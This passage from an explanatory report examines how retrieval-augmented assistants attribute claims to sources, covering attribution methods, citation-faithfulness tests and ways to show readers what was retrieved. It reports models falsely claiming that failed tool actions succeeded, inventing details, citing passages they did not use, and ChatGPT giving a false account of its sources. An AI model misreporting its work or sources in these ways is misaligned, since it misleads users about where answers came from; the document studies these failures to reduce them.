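The main drawback is the repeated runs. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence back through earlier turns of a conversation, needed 64 runs over the conversation each time it used ContextCite and one each time it used attention. Researchers have found several ways to reduce this computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses attention to predict what removing a passage would do. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up the removal of one source at a time, for instance by using a smaller model to rule out unpromising sources first. SelfCite, a training method covered in a later section, uses the effects of removing text as a reward.

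The method takes little compute for a short fragment. The factory example needs at most eight runs, and one run can score every sentence in the answer. The method is harder to run with a commercial assistant, because the developer needs the model's probability for a fixed piece of text, and the citation interfaces described above do not return it.

A passage can have a high weight without supporting the statement. The headline names the company, which alone could make any sentence about the company more likely, including one about its losses. Repetition can also distort the weights. If two passages both give the date, removing only one changes little. ContextCite tests random subsets of the passages, sometimes leaving out both, so it divides the credit between them. Removing one passage at a time might give credit to neither. The same problem arises if the answer gives the date twice, because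 the model can copy the second mention from the first.

### When nothing matches

None of these methods can point to text that never arrived. A span without a source is therefore a candidate for recalled or inferred content. The claim that the factory is closing because of the company's losses should have no valid ID, no quotation and no passage that entails it. But there are several other reasons why a span might have no source:

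- **The model left out the citation.** It may have used the newspaper's paragraph and simply not marked it.
- **The software did not look.** One of Google's answer services scores how well sources support each claim, but it skips claims that it decides do not need checking. These come back with no score and no sources.
- **The support is split.** A test that checks one passage at a time can miss a statement that follows from two of them.
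- **The wording is too different.** The newspaper wrote that production will stop, and the assistant wrote that the factory will close. A strict test may reject the match, although the headline makes the meaning clear.
- **The model already knew the fact.** Removing a passage then changes little, even if the passage supports the statement.

The software should test each span against all the retrieved text together, including the headline, before labelling it. If the span still has no match, "no source found in the text received" is a more accurate label than "from the model's memory", because the software has only checked the text. A span with a source may still have come from the model's memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found in *Cited but Unused* that entailment tests were no better than chance at spotting recalled statements with citations, and that methods based on removing passages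 were only slightly better.

### Citations that appear to cover too much

Suppose the fetch had returned only the headline, "Company to close factory", and the assistant wrote "The factory will close with the loss of about 400 jobs", followed by a link to the newspaper. The link leads to the right article, but the number came from the other outlet's snippet.

This mistake is very hard to detect when a citation contains only an address, because the headline and the whole article share an address. If the headline has its own ID, the software can compare the sentence with the headline's four words and find that they do not mention jobs. The link should also show the reader that the assistant received only the headline.

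The other common mistake comes from where the citation goes in the answer. One of OpenAI's sample prompts tells the model to put citations at the end of a paragraph unless the paragraph is long. For the factory, this could produce:

> The factory will close on 30 June. About 400 jobs will go. The company made losses last year. [N2]

Only the first sentence comes from `[N2]`, but many readers would assume that the citation covers all three. Software also has trouble telling which sentences a citation covers. Research reports often do not cite every sentence separately, so Hirsch and colleagues had to use a language model to match citations to sentences.

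OpenAI's other sample prompts avoid this by putting each citation at the end of the sentence it supports, or inside the sentence if the sentence makes several claims. For partly retrieved pages, developers should place citations this way and treat each one as covering only its own sentence or clause. The sentence about the losses would then have no citation, so both the reader and the software could identify it as needing a source or a warning.

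## Checking whether a cited passage was really used

To find out whether a model used a passage it cited, researchers change the passages and see how this affects the answer, or they examine the model's internal state while it writes. Comparing a sentence with its cited passage cannot show whether the model used the passage.

### What makes a citation faithful

Under the definition from Wallat and colleagues, a faithful citation needs more than a retrieved document that supports the statement: the document must also have had a causal effect on it. No single test settles that last condition, so they propose two things that should hold for any faithful citation:

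- If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or reach the same statement by another route, such as a second document or its memory.
- If someone adds irrelevant text to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

The first condition is hard to test because the assistant may be able to reach the same answer another way. Suppose the assistant did take 30 June from the newspaper, and a tester then changes the date in the newspaper's text. The assistant might reject the new date as implausible and answer 30 June from memory instead. The unchanged answer would then be weak evidence of where the original one came from.

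### Moving a citation by planting words

Wallat and colleagues tested the second condition on Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then copied a cited statement, usually two to four tokens long, onto the end of another passage and asked again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated text doesn't support the answer, so a citation that moves there suggests the model was matching words.

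The model made the same statement again in 63–70% of cases. When it did, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. The researchers then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in its context.

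Khan and Bhuyan also added a control missing from the original test by measuring how often the model cited the passage without the planted words. This rate is zero for a relevant but uncited passage, because removing the words restores the original context. Planting moved 14.0% and 14.8% of citations on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set of web pages. The control matters far more for passages the model had already cited elsewhere. The model cited such a passage somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time after planting, but 100% of the time without it. However, planting raised the rate of citations for the same claim by 11–20 percentage points.

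These rates are well below most of those for Command R+, but the model, citation format and scoring all differed. Three search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model, using rewards for correct answers, did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that moves its citation may be following instructions to answer only from the passages, since the planted words really are in the passage it now cites. The test shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have taken the name from the Ledger article and then attached the wrong citation number.

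Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible reason inside another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran it twice on questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that gave the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts changed its tendency to begin a citation. That tendency depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. Copying the state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The state at the answer word, where one would expect a faithful citation to originate, was not among those with the most effect.

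Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with the process that produces the answer. They did not trace how the answer is produced, so they could not measure how much the two processes overlap, and most of their analysis used a single short document. If larger models behave similarly, though, fragments are a difficult case. The newspaper's headline names the company, and that alone might lead a model to cite the newspaper for any sentence about the company, including the one about its losses.

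### Replacing a fact and asking again

Abbas and colleagues tested whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from its memory. They chose a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model wrote 1967, so it had used the passages. When the edited passages gave 1952 for *Smokey and the Bandit*, the same model still wrote 1977, so it had used its memory. The researchers discarded answers that gave neither the original number nor the false one.

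Six open models were each given 800 questions, with five Wikipedia passages per question. For each model, between 417 and 498 claims gave a clear result.

| Model | Claims from memory | Of those, how many had a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
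| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of the claims they recalled from memory, about as often as to claims they took from the passages. Readers therefore can't use the presence of a citation to tell the two apart. Within the Qwen family, the rate of relying on memory mostly rose with model size, perhaps because larger models store more information, but Llama's rate was nearly twice that of a Qwen model of similar size. These results don't establish a rate for the leading assistants, which are much larger.

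The rates also depend on how far off the false number is. Qwen2.5 7B kept its original answer in 4.6% of cases when the false year was two to five years off, 8.2% when it was off by the usual 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200 years. It is sensible to reject a year that puts a television series in the nineteenth century, so the smallest change gives the best estimate of ordinary reliance on memory. That estimate is 4.6% for the 7B model and 8.5% for the 14B model, the only two that Abbas and colleagues tested this way.

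The 14B model sometimes did better than just choosing between the planted value and the one from its training. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be a mistake in the material. About a quarter of its answers included the planted value, the value from its training, and an objection to the source. Abbas and colleagues reasonably count these as answers from the passages, but they are more useful to a reader than answers that only repeat the passage, because they show both sources and the disagreement.

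An early version of the test changed the text of each passage but not the title, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still gave the true year. A model that read the year in the title appeared to be answering from memory. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Three volunteers then judged 120 of the 14B model's answers without seeing the labels, and their majority verdict matched the corrected labels 83% of the time.

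The highest rate here, 15.7%, is far below the 57% from the planting test, but the two figures measure different failures. The planting test detects citations that move to a passage with no real evidence, while replacing a fact detects answers that do not depend on the passages.

### Looking for recalled claims without a second answer

Editing passages and asking again is practical in a test but slow in a live assistant, so Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways to score the same claims without generating another answer. They rated each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen recalled claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

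| What the method measures | Average result over six models |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions at the disputed word, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| The same kind of change, averaged over the sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of removing or isolating passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 0.51 |

All four entailment checkers did no better than guessing. Abbas and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes. This is true of ordinary passages, where even a perfect entailment checker would find no contradiction, but it does not fully explain this result, because the edited passages contradicted the recalled claims. On Qwen2.5 7B, the cited passage contained the claimed number in none of the 35 recalled cases and in 96.5% of the others, so a plain text search for the number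 would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checkers' failure to detect changed dates is a good reason to add an exact comparison of numbers and dates to any entailment test.

ContextCite, which estimates influence by removing random sets of passages, scored 0.507 on the only model on which the researchers ran it in full. Removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer at once and does not force the model to choose between them.

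The best signal comes from a single word. Before a model writes a year, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives 1977 a probability of 90% without the passages and 95% with them, the passages added almost no information. If its probabilities were spread over a dozen years without the passages and the passages moved nearly all of them to one, the passages were decisive. Abbas and colleagues measure the change in entropy, which is how spread out the probabilities are. Another standard way to compare the two sets of predictions did equally well.

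The comparison between running the model with and without the passages is needed because the same quantities, measured only with the passages present, were no better than guessing on five of the six models. A supporting passage makes the model confident whether or not it already knew the answer. Asking the model to rate its confidence while the page is in its context would probably have the same problem.

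A live system would also have to find the word to check. When the researchers scored every number in the answer and used the most suspicious one, the result for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### When a warning is worth giving

Suppose an assistant uses such a score to flag claims with a warning like "this may not come from the cited source". Some flags will be wrong. Let a false flag cost 1 unit and a missed recalled claim cost *c* units. Precision, *p*, is the share of flags that are correct. A correct flag saves *c* and a false one costs 1, so the average gain per flag is:

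```
p × c − (1 − p)  =  p × (1 + c) − 1
```

This is positive only when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *c* is 1 and more than half of the flags must be correct for flagging to do more good than harm. None of the six models reached that level on Abbas and colleagues' main set of questions. The highest precision was 0.45, with the 14B model. Out of 100 flags, 45 would be correct and 55 false, for a net loss of 10 units.

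If a missed recalled claim is three times as bad as a false flag, *c* is 3 and a quarter of the flags must be correct to break even. The same 100 flags now prevent 135 units of weighted error and add 55, a net gain of 80. This is arguably the more realistic case, since a false flag only sends the reader to check a sound citation, while a missed claim misleads the reader about its source. Even so, flagging reduced the total weighted error by 32.1% for the 14B model, 7.4% for the 1.5B model and 2.9% for Llama, and did not reduce it for the other three.

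Recalled claims are rare, so most of a detector's flags can be wrong. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 60% of recalled claims and wrongly flag 20% of the others. If 80 of 1,000 claims were recalled, it would flag 48 correctly and 184 wrongly, for a precision of 0.21. It would be worth using only if missing a recalled claim were nearly four times as bad as a false flag. The 14B model had the highest precision partly because about a fifth of the claims in that analysis were recalled.

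A developer can use the formula for any warning about sources, including those based on a missing quotation or an invalid ID. It doesn't account for the risk that readers who see many false warnings will start ignoring the correct ones.

### What the model knew and what it used

Better detectors of the same kind would still face a more basic problem. Abbas and colleagues divided the claims from Qwen2.5 7B by whether the model could produce the value without any passages. Of the 220 claims where it could, 13.2% came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the 205 where it could not. The model was therefore over four times as likely to answer from memory when it could produce the value unaided, so a signal that detects prior knowledge will look useful.

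The model still followed the edited passage for 191 of the 220 claims it already knew, so a detector that flagged the passage as unused for every known fact would be wrong 87% of the time. When the researchers tested only known facts, where this check matters, the best signal's score fell to 0.65.

The swap test has a related weakness. It makes the passages disagree with the model's memory and records which one the answer follows. In ordinary retrieval the two usually agree and either would have been enough on its own, so the question of which one the model used may not have a single answer. The causal definition works best when the passage contains information the model didn't already have.

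### Reading the model's internal state

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid the problem by leaving the model only one source for each name, either its memory or the passage. They took names from Wikipedia passages and tested in three ways whether a model could recall each one without help. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so that the model had to complete a sentence from memory. Otherwise, they left the name in, so that the model had to read it.

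The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it wrote each completion. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that uses these numbers to label the answer as recalled or read. On new examples from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best probes scored up to 0.96 out of 1. Without further training, a simple linear probe was also 92–99.6% accurate on two other sets of questions, one that required reading and one that required recall. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65–0.68, so the wording also helped distinguish recalled answers from read ones, but much less reliably than the activations.

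In all of this data, however, an answer that is in the passage is also an answer that the model took from the passage. A probe could score well by detecting that the answer is available in the text, without detecting what the model used. Four further tests help to tell these apart:

| Test | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A known fact with an unrelated paragraph | Probe labelled 92% as recalled | That any text in the context counts as use |
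| The correct answer appears in an unrelated paragraph | 72% accuracy for a linear probe, 54% for a more complex one | That the linear probe only looks for matching words |
| The passage contradicts what the model knows | Scores of 0.77–0.81 | That the probe works only when one source is available |
| Memory and passage both give the answer | Probe labelled 87.1% as read | That the probe only detects stored knowledge |

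The last row matters most for citations. Brink and colleagues conclude that models usually prefer the passage when either source would be enough. That may be true, and it fits the finding that Qwen2.5 7B usually followed the edited passages. But nobody knows which source the model used in these cases, so the 87.1% cannot be checked. A probe that detected only whether the passage supports the answer would give much the same figure.

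The probe therefore only partly overcomes the limit. It does more than detect what the model knew, and it has some success when the sources disagree. When they agree, it may be detecting only that the passage contained the information, not that the model used it. It also needs retraining for each model, which took about $2 in data preparation and 10 hours on one processor, and it struggles with answers that do not centre on a name.

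In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a model's memory and the passage agree. They compared nine models' internal states with and without a passage, and could often tell whether the passage was old enough to have been in the training data. They scored between 0.71 and 0.95 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, while methods that used only the probability of the text scored below 0.60. But having seen a passage in training only makes recall possible, and Yu and colleagues say their method does not certify which source produced a given answer.

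### Asking the model where it got the answer

The natural way for a user to check is to ask the model. ChatGPT's false account of how it got Press Gazette's figures is a reason to treat such replies with caution, but they may not be entirely made up. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question, then asked each model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

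After the model answered and before they asked this second question, the researchers altered the stored results of its earlier processing. When they replaced the document, the reply did not change, although the model could quote the new document. When they replaced the stored state for the question and answer with the state from a run with the same words but a different document, the reply changed every time. The reply therefore depended on a trace of how the model had processed the question and answer, not on rereading the document to work out a plausible source.

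It is less clear what the trace records. When asked for the capital of France, the models answered "Paris" with or without a helpful document, but they credited the document when it contained the answer. They might have used the document, or the trace might only record that the answer was in it. Afendulev and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations, and they do not claim that such replies are reliable in general. If an assistant's software drops page text between turns, the trace would probably be lost too, because the model would process the conversation again without the page. The fetch log is a better source than the trace.

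### What works with closed models

Developers rarely have access to a commercial assistant's activations, which are needed for a probe, or its probabilities, which are needed for the best signal from Abbas and colleagues. They can still change the input and read the output, which is enough for the swap test and the planting test.

The simplest method is to remove the evidence and ask again. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) describes this check on ten models, using questions in Spanish about Mexican regulations. The models answered 16–36% of the questions correctly without the evidence and 97–100% with it, so memory cannot explain most of the correct answers they gave with the evidence. When a model answers a question correctly both times, the check cannot show whether it used the evidence or its memory.

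Another method replaces familiar names and numbers with invented ones. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) did this to 100 Wikipedia excerpts, keeping each text's structure and the reasoning each question required. All nine models tested, including the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on the invented versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. Yet when the models failed, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Familiarity helped them reason about the text, and a label of "recalled" or "retrieved" does not capture this kind of influence from training.

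A developer could test the factory answer like this:

1. **Save the inputs.** Keep the fragment, the search snippet and the tool's records, and turn off live search. Otherwise the model might find the true date on another page.
2. **Change the date everywhere.** Replace 30 June with a plausible alternative such as 7 July. The fetch record must change too, because its "last words" field repeats the date, just as the passage titles did in the flawed test.
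3. **Ask several times.** A closed model may answer differently on each run. If it consistently gives 7 July, the date comes from the supplied text. If it keeps to 30 June, it has another source or has rejected the edit.
4. **Remove the newspaper's paragraphs and the snippet.** Anything specific that remains in the answer, such as the company's losses, did not depend on them.

This takes several extra answers per question, so it works better as a regular test on a sample of pages than as a check on every reply. The edited answers must never reach a user.

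### What changes when only a fragment arrives

Nearly all of these experiments gave the model text that contained the answer, and none used an article that broke off partway, so their rates should not be applied to partly retrieved pages. A model answering three questions from two paragraphs is likely to rely more on its memory than one given five complete passages, and if a newspaper article is its only source, any citation it adds will point to that article. The share of recalled claims that carry a newspaper link could therefore be much higher than 15.7%, but nobody has measured it.

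Fragments make it easier, in one respect, to tell where a statement came from. If the received text does not mention the company's losses, the model cannot have read about them there. The software can check this in its record of the text, without probabilities, activations or a second answer. It is harder to tell whether the model used the passage when the passage and the model's memory agree, but this happens only for statements that the fragment supports, so the citation at least points the reader to text that supports the statement.

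News articles help too, because much of what they report is new. If a company announced a factory's closing date last week, a model cannot have learned that date in training, but it could have learned background such as who owns the factory, how many people worked there, and how the company did last year. Articles often give these details in their later paragraphs, and they are the details a model can most easily fill in. A developer with limited time should check background statements first, starting with whether the received text contains them.

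## Wording and displaying the answer for the reader

By the time the assistant writes its answer about the factory, the software has a record of what it retrieved, a list of gaps and a source for each supported statement. The user sees this information only if it is shown in the answer or on the screen around it.

### Requiring the model to state its evidence

The status line that Sethi and colleagues tested makes a model declare that a retrieval failed. An evidence contract goes further and also covers how the model explains the failure. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed. For example, a web page had timed out, an attachment was missing, or the only available data was out of date. The model received the user's request and a record of the failure, and had to write a reply. Each model did every task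 twice under each of three instructions:

- The baseline asked for an accurate and helpful response.
- The transparency instruction also told the model not to claim, without evidence, that it had seen, checked or completed anything. It had to disclose the limitation and offer a next step.
- The evidence contract required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

The researchers scored all 3,600 replies by hand. They marked a reply as a false success if it claimed without support that the blocked action had worked. They marked it as containing a fabricated detail if it gave specifics, such as a quotation or a number, that the model had no evidence for.

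| Outcome | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Fabricated detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The transparency instruction helped some models much more than others. It cut false successes from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. With the contract, no model's rate of false successes exceeded 2.0%.

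Most of the mistakes came from a few kinds of request. In a fifth of the tasks, the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, and the first three models tested falsely claimed success in 85.0% of their baseline replies. These replies account for 17 of the 28.5 percentage points in those models' overall rate of false success. The models also made many errors when asked to conceal the failure, but almost none when the request was neutral or urgent. A user who simply asks about the factory is therefore unlikely to be told that a visibly failed fetch succeeded. The risk is probably higher if the user asks whether a strike caused the closure and insists on "yes" or "no". However, each kind of request came with different tasks, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

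The experiment also doesn't show which change helped, because the contract changed the wording, rules and layout of the reply all at once. Every tool call failed, so the experiment didn't measure how often the contract leads a model to reject a good result. Zhu and colleagues report no second, independent scoring, and whoever scored the replies could recognise the contract by its four fields.

Most importantly here, no task involved a partly successful retrieval. When nothing arrives, an honest explanation and a sensible next step are nearly all that a useful reply can offer. A reply based on a fragment also has to get the retrieved part right. A developer could adapt the four fields like this:

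```
STATUS: PARTIAL
EVIDENCE: closing date - newspaper, paragraph 2
          job figure - other outlet, crediting the newspaper
LIMITATION: newspaper text stops after paragraph 2 (paywall);
            reason for the closure not found
NEXT ACTION: user can paste in the full report
```

Few readers want a form instead of an answer, so the model could fill in the fields first, then write ordinary prose from them. Zhu and colleagues did not test this. As with the table of gaps, software should check the finished prose against the fields.

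### Three ways to write the factory answer

Suppose the assistant has opened the other outlet's page, which credits the job figure to the newspaper, and that two searches for the reason have found nothing. A seamless answer hides all of this:

> The factory will close on 30 June, with the loss of about 400 jobs, after a year of financial losses. [newspaper]

An over-hedged answer sounds more careful but is hardly more informative:

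> It appears that the factory may close on or around 30 June, although plans can change. Some reports suggest that roughly 400 jobs could be affected, but I can't be certain of this. The decision may be linked to financial difficulties. My information may be incomplete or out of date, so please check important details with an official source. [newspaper]

This version casts doubt on the date, which the newspaper states plainly, and still implies that the losses explain the closure. The user can't tell which statement is weakest because all three are hedged the same way. And if the newspaper had written that the factory may close unless the company finds a buyer, the user couldn't tell the newspaper's "may" from the assistant's.

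A well-marked answer is specific about both the facts and the gaps:

> The factory will close on 30 June, according to the first two paragraphs of the newspaper's report. [newspaper] A paywall blocked the rest. Another outlet reports about 400 job losses and credits the figure to the same report. [other outlet] I didn't find the reason for the closure in those paragraphs or in two further searches. If you have a subscription, you can paste in the full text and I'll look for the reason and check the job figure.

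It follows five rules that a developer can put in the system prompt:

1. **Say what you read and where it stopped.** "The first two paragraphs" is more useful than "part of the article", because the user can judge how much might be missing.
2. **Answer the covered parts first.** The user asked for a date and gets it in the opening words. The limit comes in the same sentence, so a user who stops reading there still sees it.
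3. **Attach each origin to its own statement.** The date and the job figure are in separate sentences with separate links.
4. **Name the gap in the user's terms.** The user asked why the factory is closing, so the answer should mention the missing reason as well as the paywall.
5. **Offer a next step that could fill the gap.** Pasting in the full text might supply the reason. "Consult an official source" leaves the user to work out what to look for.

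The well-marked answer leaves out the company's past losses. Even with an accurate label, such as "from my training data", mentioning them when the answer gives no reason for the closure would encourage the user to connect the two. If the user asks for background on the company, the assistant can mention the losses, label them, and add that nothing it read links them to the closure.

### Why a general disclaimer is not enough

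Many assistants display a sentence such as "AI can make mistakes, so check important information" with every answer. The wording is the same whether the assistant read a whole report or only two paragraphs, so the user can't tell from it how much was read or which statement to check.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) identifies this repetition across many kinds of answer as a particular problem with AI warnings. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) included a fixed disclaimer in its experiment but cautions that the effect may not last in long-term use. As one alternative, it proposes showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely. A partly retrieved page is a good occasion for one, and the assistant can state the specific problem.

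### What citations do to trust and checking

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Some participants unknowingly got random citations, taken from other people's questions. In the statistical analysis, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points and their being random lowered it by 0.27, leaving a net gain of about 0.13 for random citations. The researchers conclude that even random citations raise trust. Their direct comparison gives that claim less support, because people who had checked the random citations trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

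Participants rarely checked the citations, though. They could see the address behind a number just by hovering over it, but they did so for only 9.77% of the answers with citations.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment that more strongly supports the concern about bad citations. In it, 4,927 US adults saw answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Adding references raised trust slightly, by 0.091 points on a 7-point scale. Replacing one reference with a broken or irrelevant link in some answers made no detectable difference to trust, so readers did not seem to notice the bad link.

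Neither experiment measured whether readers caught mistakes, but *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) did. In that study, 308 people received hard questions with two possible answers. Each question came with an AI answer that was right or wrong, with or without an explanation and three real, relevant sources.

| What accompanied the AI's answer | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
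|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The study deliberately used questions that most people get wrong, so wrong answers were often more persuasive than correct ones. Sources helped people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, but they reduced acceptance of wrong answers less when the answer also included an explanation, as an assistant's reply usually does.

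Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened at least one source and 24.2% of the time if they opened none. Opening sources may not explain all of this difference, because more careful people may be more likely to click.

A link to a paywalled page may make users trust the whole answer more, even though most of them can check only the page's opening. This is another reason to mention the paywall.

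### Highlights and confidence labels

Colouring parts of an answer can show which statements have support, and Li and Aral tested something similar. Green meant that Google had found similar content, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, and orange alone lowered it more than orange and green together. Lower trust may have been right for the orange statements, since the researchers had chosen claims with conflicting evidence online. But readers also spent about five seconds less on each page when it had highlights, and about six seconds more when it had references. The highlights may have discouraged them from reading rather than prompted them to check the statements.

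Other experiments coloured text according to the model's own uncertainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer medical questions with an AI that was wrong half the time. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. With a diagram that rated each step of the AI's reasoning, people clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%. Neither display made people more accurate, nor did a single score for the whole answer.

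It seems plausible that people either treat detailed marks as a sign that someone has already checked the answer or assume that unmarked text is safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for rating the uncertainty of each span, warns about the second possibility. If the assistant coloured only the recalled sentence about the factory's losses, a reader could reasonably take the job figure as confirmed.

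The word "confidence" causes similar confusion. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, who variously took it to mean the chance that an answer was correct, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it matched the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer for them. In a follow-up experiment with 5,151 people, the researchers assigned confidence labels without regard to whether the responses were correct. Responses labeled high-confidence scored 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy and those labeled low-confidence scored 3.62, a difference almost exactly as large as the one between correct and incorrect responses.

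Labels for partly retrieved pages should describe what was retrieved, as in "Read: first two paragraphs", rather than give a confidence level. Readers could take "medium confidence" to refer to the date, the source or the whole answer.

### Telling readers about missing sources and missing points

The study closest to the factory problem, *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), tested plain statements about an answer's origin and gaps. Researchers showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers and asked which they trusted more. One answer in each pair came from relevant passages that covered the question well. The other came from the model's training alone or covered only one aspect of the question. Participants then saw the same pair with accurate notices, some warning that an answer had "no traceable origin" and others listing points it might have missed.

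Participants preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without notices and in 165 with them. Notices that linked individual statements to sources, or warned that there were no such links, most often led participants to switch from the worse answer to the better one, doing so in 27 cases. Notices about the answer's sources as a whole did so in 23 cases, and notices about missing points in 19.

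This is encouraging, but real users see only one answer and can't compare it with a better one. Participants also knew that they were comparing answers, and each saw the pair without notices first. Even so, they failed to choose the better answer in 135 comparisons with notices. Their comments show that they often preferred an answer that was clearer or gave more practical advice. A well-marked answer therefore also has to be easy to use.

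### Choosing a form of display

| Form | In the factory answer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the sentence | "according to the first two paragraphs" | Stays with the text when someone copies it or hears it read aloud | Gives nothing to check without a link |
| Numbered link | A small "1" after the date | Takes little space | Looks the same for a fragment and a whole page |
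| Highlighting by origin | One colour for retrieved text, another for recalled text | Shows the mix of origins at a glance | Needs a key, and unmarked text may look verified |
| Status line | "Read: headline and 2 paragraphs. The rest is behind a paywall." | Applies to the whole answer | Doesn't show which statement came from where |
| Hover text with the quoted passage | The newspaper's sentence giving 30 June | Lets the reader check without leaving the answer | Stays hidden until the reader looks for it |

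The sentence itself should state anything the user needs to know to avoid being misled, because other ways of showing it are easy to miss or lose. The wording also needs a link beside it, because a phrase like "according to reports" makes a claim sound authoritative without letting the reader identify the source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots. Among answers containing something a user could check, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The saved conversations may have lost some links, so the true gap could be smaller.

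The best addition to a link is the quoted passage, because it makes checking quicker. Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted to see excerpts and generally preferred sections that open within the answer to pop-up panels. Sections that open with a tap also work on phones, which don't support hovering. In an eight-person test described in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), people who had no supporting passage, or an inadequate one, often searched the document for keywords instead. One participant said that it helped to highlight sentences in a long passage and match them to parts of the answer.

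Highlighting the source passage in this way seems safer than colouring the answer because it directs attention to the evidence, but it can still mislead. *HoT* (2025), which highlights the facts in a question that an answer relies on, raises the concern that highlights may lead people to accept wrong answers.

For the factory, a short status line above the answer, two links that open quoted passages, and clearly marked wording would be enough. Colour adds little when the answer has only four or five sentences.

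### Do marks just add clutter?

The well-marked answer is about 80 words long, compared with 20 for the seamless one. If nine in ten cited answers go unchecked, as Ding and colleagues found, a developer might reasonably ask why the assistant should make everyone read details that few people use.

Low click rates are a good reason to avoid long lists of citations. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, going from one citation to five barely changed trust, although people given five were more likely to check at least one. Low click rates are an even better reason to state the main limits in words, because someone who never opens a link can still read that the assistant received two paragraphs and found no reason for the closure. The over-hedged answer has 59 words and includes neither fact, so length alone is a poor measure of clutter.

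Developers can also show notices only when they matter. If the whole report arrives and answers all three questions, the assistant needs to give only the facts and their links. When something is missing, it should mention whatever could change the user's conclusion and leave the rest in the expandable record. The user needs to know that the reason is missing, but probably not that the fragment was 96 words long or that it was fetched at 10:42.

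A user may still want a very short reply. The assistant can cut the offer of a next step and the details of its searches before it cuts the gap itself:

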